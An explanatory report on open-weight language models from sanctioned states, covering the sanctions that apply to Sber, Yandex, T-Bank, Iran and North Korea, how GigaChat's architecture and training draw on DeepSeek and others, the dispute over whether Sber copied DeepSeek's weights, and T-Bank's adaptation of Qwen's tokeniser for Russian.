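# Open-weight language models from Russia and other sanctioned states

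## Open weights, base models and sanctions: the background

On 26 November 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, released GigaChat 4, a language model that anyone can download. It has 708 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. The Russian state controls Sber, and the United States has had the bank under blocking sanctions since 2022. These sanctions freeze its property in America and bar Americans from dealing with it. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that Sber released the finished model under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, along with its base version and intermediate results from training.

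GigaChat 4 is an open-weight model, meaning its trained parameters, or weights, are publicly available. Several Russian companies publish such models. Iranian developers build Persian-language systems, often from American or Chinese weights. North Korea uses AI but has not published any widely known model. Sanctions are meant to keep advanced technology from all three states, but they can still download much of what American and Chinese laboratories release for free.

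### Files that nobody can take back

A closed model runs on its owner's servers, so the owner can cut off a customer by closing their account. An open-weight model runs wherever someone has copied it, with no connection to the publisher, so the publisher cannot shut it off.

Others have already posted copies of Sber's earlier models on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* is a 432-billion-parameter GigaChat model that a developer compressed to a four-bit number format. *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B*, posted by Necent, appears to be an unmodified copy of a smaller model. If Sber deleted its own pages, these copies and any private ones would remain.

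Hardware limits the spread of these models more than law does. In an eight-bit format each parameter takes one byte, so GigaChat 4's weights alone take up about 708 gigabytes. Sber suggests running it on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in all. A four-bit version would need roughly half the space for its weights but would usually be somewhat less accurate.

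A licence is the copyright holder's permission to use a work, and it settles less than its prominence in press releases suggests. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice, and it has no expiry date. Other licences are more restrictive. Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, notes that the 37-billion-parameter model in the same family as the flagship comes with a non-commercial licence for individuals. No licence can waive a sanctions law, and none obliges the publisher to release its training data or a next version. A restrictive licence also depends on a court to enforce it, so an American company could do little if a ministry in Tehran broke its terms.

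### How developers build a model

The work starts with pretraining. The developer sets the network's parameters to random values and feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from those before it. The error on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average error. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a reliable assistant.

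A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Starting from someone else's base model is tempting because the developer can train on far fewer tokens. Sber's target for GigaChat 4 was about 20 trillion tokens. Training a finished base model of the same size on another 100 billion tokens of Persian would take about one two-hundredth of the compute.

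That shortcut is called continued pretraining. Developers resume training the model on the same prediction task, but with new text, to improve it in a particular language or field. They often also replace the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because one designed for English breaks Russian or Persian words into many small pieces, making the model slower and more expensive to run.

Fine-tuning comes later and is usually much shorter. The developer trains the model on example questions with good answers, or rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. This turns a base model into a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool for one company's paperwork.

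In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Without the weights, the developer can still train the student on answers collected from a chat service. Distillation complicates any claim of independence, since a model may contain no foreign weights and still have gained much of its ability from a foreign teacher.

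Many recent large models, including GigaChat 4, are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router scores the experts for each token. In each of these layers, GigaChat 4's router picks eight of 256 experts, and one shared expert always runs as well. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. Each token uses about 41 billion of the model's 708 billion parameters, or 6%. For a developer short of chips, this design greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, since every expert must still be stored there.

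### A ladder of dependence

"Russian model" or "Iranian model" can describe very different things, so it helps to sort these models by how much their developers took from abroad, starting with the most dependent.

1. **Running a foreign model unchanged.** A Russian bank downloads Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and serves it to its staff from its own machines. It needs processors and competent engineers, and does no training.
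2. **Fine-tuning a foreign model.** The Iranian company Part AI made its Dorna model by training Meta's Llama 3 further on Persian data. Nearly everything the model knows still comes from Meta's pretraining.
3. **Continuing its pretraining.** T-Bank, a Russian online bank, built its T-pro models on Qwen weights, with further general training for Russian before the fine-tuning.
4. **Copying a design and training new weights.** Sber's repository for an early open model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, contains program files named after DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose network design they implement. For the next generation but one, Sber's release page, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, describes models trained from scratch, without foreign base weights.
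5. **Designing independently.** DeepSeek itself is the plainer example here, since it devised attention methods that others, Sber included, now reuse.

The originality of a model's architecture is a matter of degree. Nearly every large language model descends from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and borrowing from published research is normal everywhere. Publicity can obscure this borrowing. The press release *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (ITWeb, 2026) calls GigaChat 4's architecture "proprietary", though one of its main parts is DeepSeek's sparse attention. There is a sharper distinction between continuing to train someone else's model and training a new one from random weights. A developer that has trained a model from random weights has shown that it can assemble the data, chips and staff for a full training run.

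The ladder also leaves out hardware. A laboratory could design every layer of its network and still train it entirely on American processors.

### The sanctions on each actor

On 6 April 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) fully blocked Sber (formally Sberbank) and 42 of its subsidiaries, including its technology arm. The bank had faced narrower restrictions since 2014. The legal basis for the block is Executive Order 14024, which the US president issued on 15 April 2021 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to the *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022) from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. The block automatically covers any entity in which Sberbank owns half or more, so moving GigaChat into a new subsidiary would not free it from the sanctions.

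The 2022 block on Sberbank has stayed in place despite a good deal of diplomacy. In June 2026 OFAC renewed a licence for nuclear-energy payments through sanctioned Russian banks. Shafirko, in *OFAC продлило лицензию санкционным банкам РФ на транзакции по атомной энергетике*, lists Sberbank among these banks, and it would not need the licence if it were unblocked. In October President Trump waived most of a new sanctions law, the Graham Act. According to Grozoubinski (2026), in *The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled*, the waived parts would have penalised Sberbank again, along with any firm in the world that did significant business with it. The 2022 block remained, but without the waiver companies outside America would have had a much stronger reason to avoid Sberbank.

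**Yandex**, Russia's main search company, has a more ambiguous position. Until 2024 it belonged to a Dutch parent listed on Nasdaq. In July of that year a Russian consortium completed its purchase of the Russian business for $5.4 billion, which Stolyarov and Marrow describe as a heavily discounted price in *Russia's Yandex reports record annual revenues for 2024*. The group's parent company is now YANDEX IPJSC, according to Yandex's *Annual Report 2025*, and the developers no longer have a Western owner.

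Britain sanctioned Yandex's banking arm on 16 June 2026, according to Reuters' *UK places sanctions on Russian 'shadow' ships and Yandex Bank* (2026). On 16 November the European Union sanctioned the investor Alexander Chachava, whom CNews' *Европа ввела санкции против создательницы Wildberries и совладельца «Яндекса»* (2026) identifies as a co-owner of Yandex. The EU list covered 12 people and 101 organisations, according to Kommersant's *ЕС ввел санкции против российских НПЗ, около 50 банков* (2026). Sanctions on a shareholder apply to the company only if that person owns enough of it or controls it. The parent company is not known to be under US blocking sanctions, but it would be blocked automatically if blocked persons came to own half of it between them, because the Treasury adds their holdings together.

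US controls on chip exports to Russia apply regardless of the buyer. Since 24 February 2022 the Commerce Department, acting under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has required a licence to send a wide range of semiconductors and computers to Russia, and it refuses most applications. The rule also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Yandex therefore faces much the same restrictions as Sber on buying new processors, whatever its sanctions status with the Treasury.

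**Iran.** The United States has barred almost all trade with Iran since executive orders of 1995 and 1997, also under the emergency powers act, and a further order of February 2012 blocked the property of the Iranian government. The United Nations Security Council lifted its own sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, through Resolution 2231, which included a mechanism for restoring them. Britain, France and Germany triggered that mechanism in August 2025, and the old resolutions returned on 28 September. They cover arms, nuclear and missile goods and the assets of listed persons, and contain no provisions on language models. Russia and China reject the restoration as unlawful, which weakens it in the two countries where Iran would look for chips and models.

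**North Korea.** UN sanctions on North Korea are the broadest of the three cases and bind every member state. The Security Council began them in 2006 with Resolution 1718. Resolution 2270, of March 2016, barred states from training North Koreans in subjects useful to the weapons programmes, including advanced computer simulation and related computer science. Resolution 2321, of 30 November 2016, suspended scientific and technical cooperation with anyone sponsored by or representing the North Korean state, except for medical exchanges. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a UN committee must approve each exception. In other fields, which would include most AI research, the partner's own government may allow a project if it judges that the work will not help the weapons programmes and notifies the committee beforehand. In December 2017, Resolution 2397 banned the sale to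 North Korea of machinery and electrical equipment in tariff categories that include computers and chips.

### What sanctions reach

These rules work on things that somebody has to ship, sell or sign for. A processor has a manufacturer, a dealer and a customs record. Payments go through banks, which check names against sanctions lists. A cloud contract or joint laboratory needs a second party, who can refuse and who risks prosecution by accepting. Smugglers and front companies get around these controls, but they charge for it and deliver late.

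A download offers almost none of these points of enforcement. An engineer in Tehran can download Qwen without paying anyone or signing anything, and its publisher, a Chinese company, has no duty to enforce an American embargo. A website can block Iranian addresses, but a copy made elsewhere works just as well. US export rules have also long excluded software that its maker has published for everyone, and the emergency powers act exempts "information or informational materials", though whether a file of weights qualifies is debatable. Even the suspension of scientific exchanges with North Korea covers cooperation, not reading published work.

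The law is stricter about files that go the other way, from Sber to an American. The Treasury's 2022 order forbids paying a blocked person and also forbids the "receipt of any contribution or provision of funds, goods, or services" from one. It is unclear whether a free download counts, so Faisal advises anyone in the United States to check before downloading or using GigaChat 4. Large American companies will probably avoid the model, though a student may never hear of the rule. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, is the most exposed because it is an American company and the government could press it to remove Sber's pages. Removal would make the model harder to find but would not affect existing copies elsewhere.

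Sanctions therefore slow these states most in training new models and least in using existing ones. This difference would matter a great deal if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, whether by capping the size of training runs or by no longer publishing powerful weights. Russia, Iran and North Korea might not sign. They would still have the models they had downloaded and the chips they had bought, and the agreement itself would not stop them from training further or publishing the results. Whether this would make them spoilers, parties able to wreck a deal between others, depends on how far each could get without new foreign models and hardware, and on how close to the frontier it would have to come before Washington or Beijing decided that restraint was no longer worthwhile.

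## Sber's GigaChat: new weights on a partly borrowed design

Training a new model is the step that sanctions hinder most, yet Sber has published five generations of GigaChat weights since December 2024. The company says it trained its models from scratch, while critics have accused it of renaming a DeepSeek model. Outsiders can check much of this because the files are public.

### Five generations in two years

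| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 20B-A3B | December 2024 | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | 131,000 | MIT |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 131,000 | MIT |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | November 2025 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 256,000 | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 262,000 | MIT |
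| GigaChat 3.1 Lightning | March 2026 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 256,000 | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | 262,000 | MIT |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 1,049,000 | MIT |
| GigaChat 4 37B | November 2026 | 37 billion | 4 billion | about 1 million | Non-commercial |

The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes Sber's first release, in which the company published only a small model and kept its stronger ones, Lite, Pro and Max, on its own servers. In November 2025 Sber also published a flagship model, which Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025) presented as trained from scratch. Sber's collection on Hugging Face, ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025), lists about 715 billion parameters for this model, while the official figure is 702 billion. The extra 13 billion are probably in a module for predicting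 additional tokens, which the official figure leaves out.

immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-702B-A36B* dates GigaChat 3.1 to 21 March 2026. That version kept the previous model sizes but improved the training data and doubled the flagship's context length. Sber made larger changes in July with GigaChat 3.5, cutting the total parameter count by about 40% and replacing much of the attention mechanism, the part of the network through which each token draws on earlier ones. GigaChat 4 went back up to 708 billion parameters. Faisal reports that it uses one set of weights for both quick answers and longer step-by-step reasoning, whereas 3.5 needed a separate model for each.

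### Where the parts came from

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the modern form of this idea in 2017. DeepSeek refined it in January 2024 with DeepSeekMoE, which uses many small experts instead of a few large ones, plus shared experts that process every token. Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from, and the shared experts can hold common knowledge that each of the others would otherwise have to learn.

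The GigaChat team credit both papers. Their 20-billion-parameter model has 28 layers, each with 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), and nearly every layer has 64 routed experts and two shared ones. DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter demonstration model had the same numbers of layers, heads and experts. Later GigaChat models also closely follow a DeepSeek design, that of DeepSeek V3, the Chinese laboratory's flagship of December 2024. The developer who made the compressed copy *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* describes 256 routed experts, eight of them active for each token, and three ordinary layers before the first layer with experts. All three numbers match DeepSeek V3.

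Sber also took GigaChat 3's method of saving memory, multi-head latent attention (MLA), from DeepSeek, which introduced it in May 2024 with its V2 model. As a model generates text, each ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information it passes on to them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a processor's memory. An MLA layer instead stores one short compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values of all its heads from it. In DeepSeek V3, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention with the same heads.

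Sber borrowed multi-token prediction, which Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published in April 2024. DeepSeek used a version of it in V3. An extra output module predicts one token further ahead, and the main network checks that token in its next step. If the token matches the main network's own prediction, it is kept, so one step often yields two tokens. Sber put the speed gain at about 40% in *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*. GigaChat 3.5 has two such modules, and Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives a speed-up of up to 2.2 times, compared with about 1.5 times for one module.

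### Why linear attention makes long texts cheaper

The main novelty of GigaChat 3.5 was Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh published in December 2024. A linear-attention layer keeps no list of earlier tokens. It has a table of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates it once for each token:

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − *β*ₜ *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *β*ₜ *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

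Here *S* is the state, *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value, and *I* is the identity matrix. The bracketed term erases some or all of what the state held under that key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. *β* sets how completely the new value replaces the old, and *α*, between 0 and 1, slightly shrinks everything held in the state. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by the current token's query, a vector that encodes which information to retrieve for that token.

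GigaChat 4 has 64 layers and a maximum context of about a million tokens. If every layer used full attention with DeepSeek V3's compressed cache, the cache for one document of that length would hold 64 × 576 × 1,000,000 numbers, or about 37 gigabytes at one byte each. To generate the next token, each attention head would have to make a million comparisons with earlier tokens in each layer, or 64 million per head across all layers.

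In fact, according to Faisal, 48 of the layers are Gated DeltaNet and only 16 keep a growing cache. On the same assumptions, the cache shrinks to about 9 gigabytes. Each Gated DeltaNet layer would need a state of roughly a million numbers (64 heads with a 128 × 128 table each), or about 50 million in total. The size of the state and the work per token stay the same however long the text is. Doubling the length therefore doubles the total work in these layers, while it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in a full-attention layer.

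A linear layer's fixed-size table cannot hold an exact record of a million tokens, so designers keep some layers of ordinary attention to let the model look up an exact name or clause. Sber says, according to IT Brief UK, that GigaChat 3.5 analyses long documents without losing context or accuracy, which the linear layers could not do alone. GigaChat 4 has three linear layers for every ordinary one, the same ratio as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Next, of September 2025. Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.5 gives a cache per token about a quarter the size of 3.1's, which is roughly what one would expect if three layers in four no longer kept a cache.

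GigaChat 4's remaining 16 layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek released in September 2025 with its experimental V3.2 model. A small component called the indexer uses little compute to score every earlier token for relevance, and the main attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens, 2,048 of them in DeepSeek's version. With that setting, each head at the end of a million-token text would make 2,048 full comparisons in each of these layers. The indexer still has to score the whole text, so compute still grows with length, but much more slowly than with full attention.

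Sber's own contribution lies mostly in making these parts work together. On the 3.5 model card, its engineers describe pairing each component that speeds up the model with another that keeps training stable. Large networks, for example, tend to push much of their signal through a single token or feature to keep the overall scale steady, which can add noise. GatedNorm, one of the stabilisers, multiplies each feature by a learned factor between 0 and 2. The factor starts near 1, so it changes almost nothing at first, and the network gradually learns which features to turn down. The combination of attention types also has a near precedent in Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2025 and which mixes MLA with a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. Still, training such a hybrid at 432 billion parameters takes a capable engineering team.

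### What the models learned from

The GigaChat team describe their training data most fully for their first open release, the 20-billion-parameter model. They gathered 4.4 trillion tokens of web text from Common Crawl, a free web archive. About 64% of it was English and 26% Russian, with Portuguese and Arabic making up nearly all the rest. They added 630 billion tokens from books, academic articles and reference works, and 230 billion tokens of computer code, partly from the open StarCoder2 dataset. They trained on the code between five and six times, and on the web text little more than once. Although they designed the model for Russian, it therefore learned mainly from English, and much of its data, like its architecture, was freely available.

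GigaChat 3's corpus covered at least ten languages, including Chinese, Uzbek and Kazakh. GigaChat 4's also included French, German, Japanese and languages of Russia's minority peoples. The size of GigaChat 3's corpus is uncertain. Antipov reports that Sber raised its pretraining target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion for GigaChat 4, while SourceForge's product listing, *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, gives 14 trillion for the 2025 model without a source.

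The biggest change was in synthetic data, which is text that language models write to train other models. Sber used 9 billion tokens of it for the 20-billion-parameter model and about 5.5 trillion for the GigaChat 3 line, some 600 times as much. The model card *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists questions and answers generated from existing texts, documents with notes inserted by a model, and millions of mathematics and competitive programming problems with worked solutions. Sber based the problems on PromptCoT, a method published by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Ant Group.

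Sber does not say, in either the model card or the repository, which models wrote all this text. This matters because, if those models were foreign, Sber was distilling them. Buying trillions of tokens from a foreign company's chat service would have been expensive and conspicuous, so Sber more likely ran the models on its own machines. They could have been earlier GigaChats, or they could have been DeepSeek or Qwen models, which were free to download and among the strongest open-weight models at the time.

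### From base model to assistant

After pretraining, Sber trains the base model on more material from difficult subjects, a phase it calls Stage 1.5. In version 3.1 these subjects included mathematics, physics, finance and medicine. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations comes next, and Sber used about 250,000 examples for the 20-billion-parameter model. General knowledge made up 34% of them, while science and calls to outside software made up 16% each. Paid trainers wrote dialogues and chose the best answers from different versions of the model. By version 3.1, Sber was also using other language models to check the examples, and had added exercises in which the model searches for information and cites it, or operates software tools.

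The next stage teaches the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Sber uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Stanford researchers published in 2023. Each training example has a prompt, a better answer *w* and a worse answer *l*. The standard loss, which training tries to reduce, is

−log σ( *β* log [π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − *β* log [π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)] )

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, *β* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the gap between the answers widens. A model can therefore improve its score by making the bad answer much less likely while the good one also becomes somewhat less likely, and the GigaChat team blamed this for hallucinations and instability. They gave the two answers separate weights, so as to put more emphasis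 on raising the good one, and added a term meant to hold up its probability. (As printed in their paper, that term has a plus sign and would do the opposite, presumably by mistake.)

Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview without a full preference-training stage. It added one in 3.1, using answer pairs drawn from the preview model's behaviour so that the examples would match the model's actual mistakes. It also ran this stage in FP8, an eight-bit number format that takes half the memory of the usual sixteen-bit one. Developers commonly train in sixteen bits and compress the finished model, which loses some quality. A model trained in eight bits can adjust to the rounding during training. Sber reports that this recovered the quality that compression would have lost and sometimes beat the sixteen-bit version. In 3.5, Sber used FP8 for every stage of training.

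Sber also introduced online reinforcement learning with GigaChat 3.5. Unlike DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, this method has the model write new answers during training. A scoring system rates them, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answers that score higher more likely. Sber credits this stage with the model's gains in following instructions and in head-to-head comparisons of answers.

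In those comparisons, according to *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, judged the new model's answers against those of its predecessor and of OpenAI's GPT-5. Judging a finished model does not change its weights, but if MiniMax-M2.7 also selected training examples or supplied rewards, some of its preferences would pass into GigaChat. Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.1 mentions that judges chosen by task type vetted fine-tuning and preference data, but it does not identify the judges.

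### The accusation and Sber's reply

According to AI-Radar, Sber said when it released GigaChat 3.1 that it had pretrained the models from scratch with its own data and computers, and stated, "This is not a DeepSeek fine-tune." Sber had already acknowledged in the GigaChat 3 repository that DeepSeek V3 "inspired" the flagship model.

*A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (Duo:Uno, 2025) makes the case against Sber at length. Its pseudonymous writers are television showrunners who came across the subject while researching a drama series about AI. LessWrong, an online forum, rejected the study, partly under a rule against work that relies on a language model. The writers' background is a reason for caution, but several of their facts are easy to check.

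Their most quoted evidence is a line in GigaChat 3 Ultra's configuration file that lists the architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM", though Sber had advertised a "custom" one. Valentin Mamedov, who leads GigaChat's pretraining team, replied to critics on Habr, a Russian technology site: "We took the architecture as a basis, but by no means the weights." He added that the model differed from DeepSeek V3 in parameter count and training process, and that Sber's models went through the full cycle from data collection to training on a cluster. According to Duo:Uno, Mamedov did not answer questions about whether Sber had enough hardware, or a request to comment on their findings.

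The label shows that Sber copied the design, which Mamedov concedes. Loading software uses the label to choose the program that assembles the network, so it would be the same whether the weights came from DeepSeek or from Sber's own training. Keeping the label also meant that popular programs for serving models, which already supported DeepSeek V3, could run GigaChat with little or no extra work. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used the same label in July 2025. The DeepSeek program files in Sber's 2024 repository are also evidence only of a copied design, since they contain code for building a network but no weights.

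Duo:Uno also accuse Sber of breaking DeepSeek's licence by putting the name "Salute Developers" where DeepSeek's copyright notice should be. Sber would have broken the licence this way only if it copied DeepSeek's weights or program files. Copyright does not cover a network's general design, so a company that trains new weights in a published architecture does not have to include the inventors' copyright notice.

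### How to tell copied weights from a copied design

The shapes of the layers are more informative. Duo:Uno point out that GigaChat 3 Ultra has 64 layers to DeepSeek V3's 61, and 64 attention heads per layer to its 128. The parameter counts show that the two models are otherwise close. Each of DeepSeek's experts has about 44 million parameters, so a layer of 257 experts has about 11.3 billion. Three more such layers would add 34 billion to DeepSeek's total of 671 billion, and halving the heads would remove a few billion, giving slightly over 700 billion. Sber's published total is 702 billion. Sber therefore seems to have kept even the size of DeepSeek's experts, and so to have copied the design more closely than "inspired by" suggests.

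However, the differences are evidence against copied weights. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in a network's matrices but normally not the matrices' dimensions, so ordinary fine-tuning of DeepSeek V3 would not add three layers and halve the number of heads. A developer could have changed the network's structure first. In 2023 the Korean company Upstage enlarged a model by duplicating some of its layers, then trained it further to repair the damage. Removing heads is harder. Each head computes its own attention weights over the earlier tokens. Merging two heads forces them to share one set of attention weights, which changes what the layer computes, and deleting half the heads loses whatever they had learned.

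Duo:Uno believe that both changes were meant to hide the model's origin, and that the smaller number of heads was also meant to suit weaker processors. They argue that adding layers to a trained model makes no sense for any purpose other than concealment. This assumes that Sber started from a trained model, which is what they set out to prove. A company starting from random weights has to choose some number of layers, and 64 layers is an unremarkable choice. Moonshot also reduced DeepSeek's 128 heads to 64 in Kimi K2, explaining that the additional heads improved the model only slightly and required much more computation for long contexts.

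The tokeniser is weaker evidence in either direction. A network learns a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary, so a copied model works best with the tokeniser it was trained with, and an identical tokeniser would be a reason for suspicion. GigaChat's tokeniser differs from DeepSeek's. For the 20-billion-parameter model, the GigaChat team built more than a hundred candidates and chose the one that encoded Russian, English and code most efficiently. Duo:Uno believe that GigaChat 3's tokeniser derives from Meta's Llama 3 and that Sber transplanted it into DeepSeek's network. Such transplants are possible, so a new tokeniser does not prove that the weights are new. Duo:Uno's evidence for a transplant is that the model has trouble finding the right word on politically sensitive subjects, but this is an impression from what they call limited tests.

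They again rely on behaviour, reporting that GigaChat's answers on the Tiananmen Square killings broke down into random or repeated tokens. They say this "definitively" demonstrates inherited weights because distillation would not pass on such conflicts, but they offer no experiment to support that. Chinese web pages or synthetic text from a Chinese model could also have taught GigaChat to handle the subject badly, and a fault in fine-tuning could produce gibberish without any foreign influence. A proper test would put the same questions to several models of known origin, including one distilled from DeepSeek.

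Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, give much better evidence if they begin early enough. A network with random weights spreads its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary. With 128,000 possible tokens, its average error starts near log 128,000, or about 11.8, and then falls steeply as it learns common words and grammar. A network that began as DeepSeek V3 would already have learned most of this, though it would make some extra errors at first if it had a new tokeniser. Sber published training checkpoints for GigaChat 3.5 and 4. A series that reached back to the first few per cent of training would be very hard to reconcile with copied weights, but one that began halfway through would be weak evidence. The checkpoints are also evidence only about those two generations, and Duo:Uno wrote about GigaChat 2 and 3.

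The most direct test compares the weights themselves. A tester takes the same matrix from both models, treats each as a long list of numbers *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / ( √Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ² )

A model and its light fine-tune score close to 1. Long continued pretraining lowers the score but usually leaves it far above chance. Two networks trained from different random starting weights score close to 0. For example, one matrix in a DeepSeek V3 expert has about 14.7 million entries, and two unrelated matrices of that size typically score about 0.0003 above or below 0. Someone hiding a copy could shuffle the experts, or the units within each expert, without changing the model's output, so a careful tester would first search for the best match between the two models' experts and units.

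Cruder statistics can mislead. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen. It cited a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of their attention weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied the accusation, and other commentators objected that the measure also gave high values for models with no known connection.

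Duo:Uno lists five methods, none of which compares weights. This is a serious gap, because GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview and DeepSeek V3 are both free to download, and a tester would need only a few matrices from each. No comparison of the two models' weights is widely known.

Other evidence mostly favours Sber. DeepSeek had published no language model of GigaChat 3 Lightning's size for Sber to relabel. A model derived from one of DeepSeek's should also have kept most of the original's general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Sber reports a score of 79.9% for the base version of 3.1, well below the 87.5% of a later DeepSeek base model. Duo:Uno would attribute such a gap to damage from the alterations, but less thorough pretraining is a simpler explanation.

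Duo:Uno's remaining argument concerns hardware. They count about 1,000 V100 and 700 A100 processors in Sber's public disclosures, and calculate that training GigaChat 3 Ultra on them would have taken years. This assumes that Sber disclosed all its processors. Duo:Uno also note that the A100 has no built-in support for FP8, so Sber was almost certainly using newer processors when it trained in that format in 2026. It is not clear when Sber acquired them.

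Sber probably trained GigaChat 3 from random weights, using a design copied closely from DeepSeek. The evidence for training from scratch is stronger for 3.5 and GigaChat 4, because most of their attention layers have no counterpart in DeepSeek V3 and Sber has published checkpoints. It is weaker for GigaChat 2 Max, whose weights Sber never released for outsiders to examine. None of these tests would detect distillation, because a model that starts from random weights and learns from another model's output has no reason to develop similar weight matrices. Sber would have to name the models that generated its 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens to settle that question.

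## Yandex, T-Bank and the use of foreign base models

T-Bank has been far more open than Sber about what it takes from foreign models. The bank, which has been under US blocking sanctions since July 2023, starts from Alibaba's Qwen weights and names the Chinese models that generated much of its training data. It has published enough of its method for another developer to copy most of it. Yandex trained its first large model itself, began its biggest later ones from foreign weights, and in September 2026 published a new model trained from scratch. Russia has had a law since July 2026 that puts models trained from scratch and models built on foreign weights in different categories.

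### Choosing a checkpoint

In December 2024, T-Bank published T-lite and T-pro 1.0, which it made by further training downloadable Qwen2.5 checkpoints with about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the announcement, the bank's parent group, T-Technologies (2024), asked why anyone should build expensive models of their own when they could adapt the best one on the market.

T-Bank switched to Qwen3-32B for T-pro 2.0, and *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2026) describes the work step by step. The model is cheap to run because its weights, at two bytes per parameter, take up about 64 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte H100 processor. Alibaba published Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, changes and redistribution as long as the developer keeps the copyright notices and marks modified files. T-Bank could therefore release T-pro 2.0 under the same licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence,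 by comparison, requires anyone who publishes a derived model to begin its name with "Llama 3".

Alibaba published base versions of several smaller Qwen3 models, but only the finished chat version of Qwen3-32B. T-Bank therefore had to start from a model that could already hold a conversation and reason step by step. That saved work, but the weights already reflected Alibaba's choices about tone and refusals.

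### Fitting more Russian into each token

Qwen's tokeniser starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. Alibaba derived that list from text with relatively little Russian in it, so the tokeniser splits most Russian words into multiple tokens but keeps most common English words whole. On Wikipedia, the average English word takes 1.68 tokens and the average Russian word 3.12, so generating a Russian word takes nearly twice as much computation.

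The Gen-T team replaced 34,000 of Qwen's tokens, more than a fifth of the vocabulary, with Cyrillic ones. They took the candidates from four existing tokenisers, including Qwen's own and one of OpenAI's. A tokeniser can produce a new token only if it has the merges to build it. The common ending "-ность", for example, needs a merge that joins its last two pieces, and earlier merges that produce those pieces. The team added the missing merges in four rounds, after which the tokeniser could produce about 95% of the candidates.

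The team made room for the new tokens by removing rare ones, but kept all tokens in Latin or Cyrillic letters, all punctuation, and every token one or two symbols long. Most of the deleted tokens must have come from other scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic. T-pro 2.0 probably handles those languages less efficiently than Qwen does, though the team tested only Russian and English. Because the vocabulary stayed the same size, the new tokens could use the deleted tokens' rows in the network's tables, and the network's shape didn't change.

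The average Russian word on Wikipedia now takes 2.38 tokens, 24% fewer than before, while the figure for English has not changed. A context of 32,768 tokens holds about 13,800 words of such Russian text, up from 10,500. Other languages in Cyrillic script also need fewer tokens. Kyrgyz, for which Qwen's tokeniser was especially inefficient, went from 4.35 tokens per word to 3.09.

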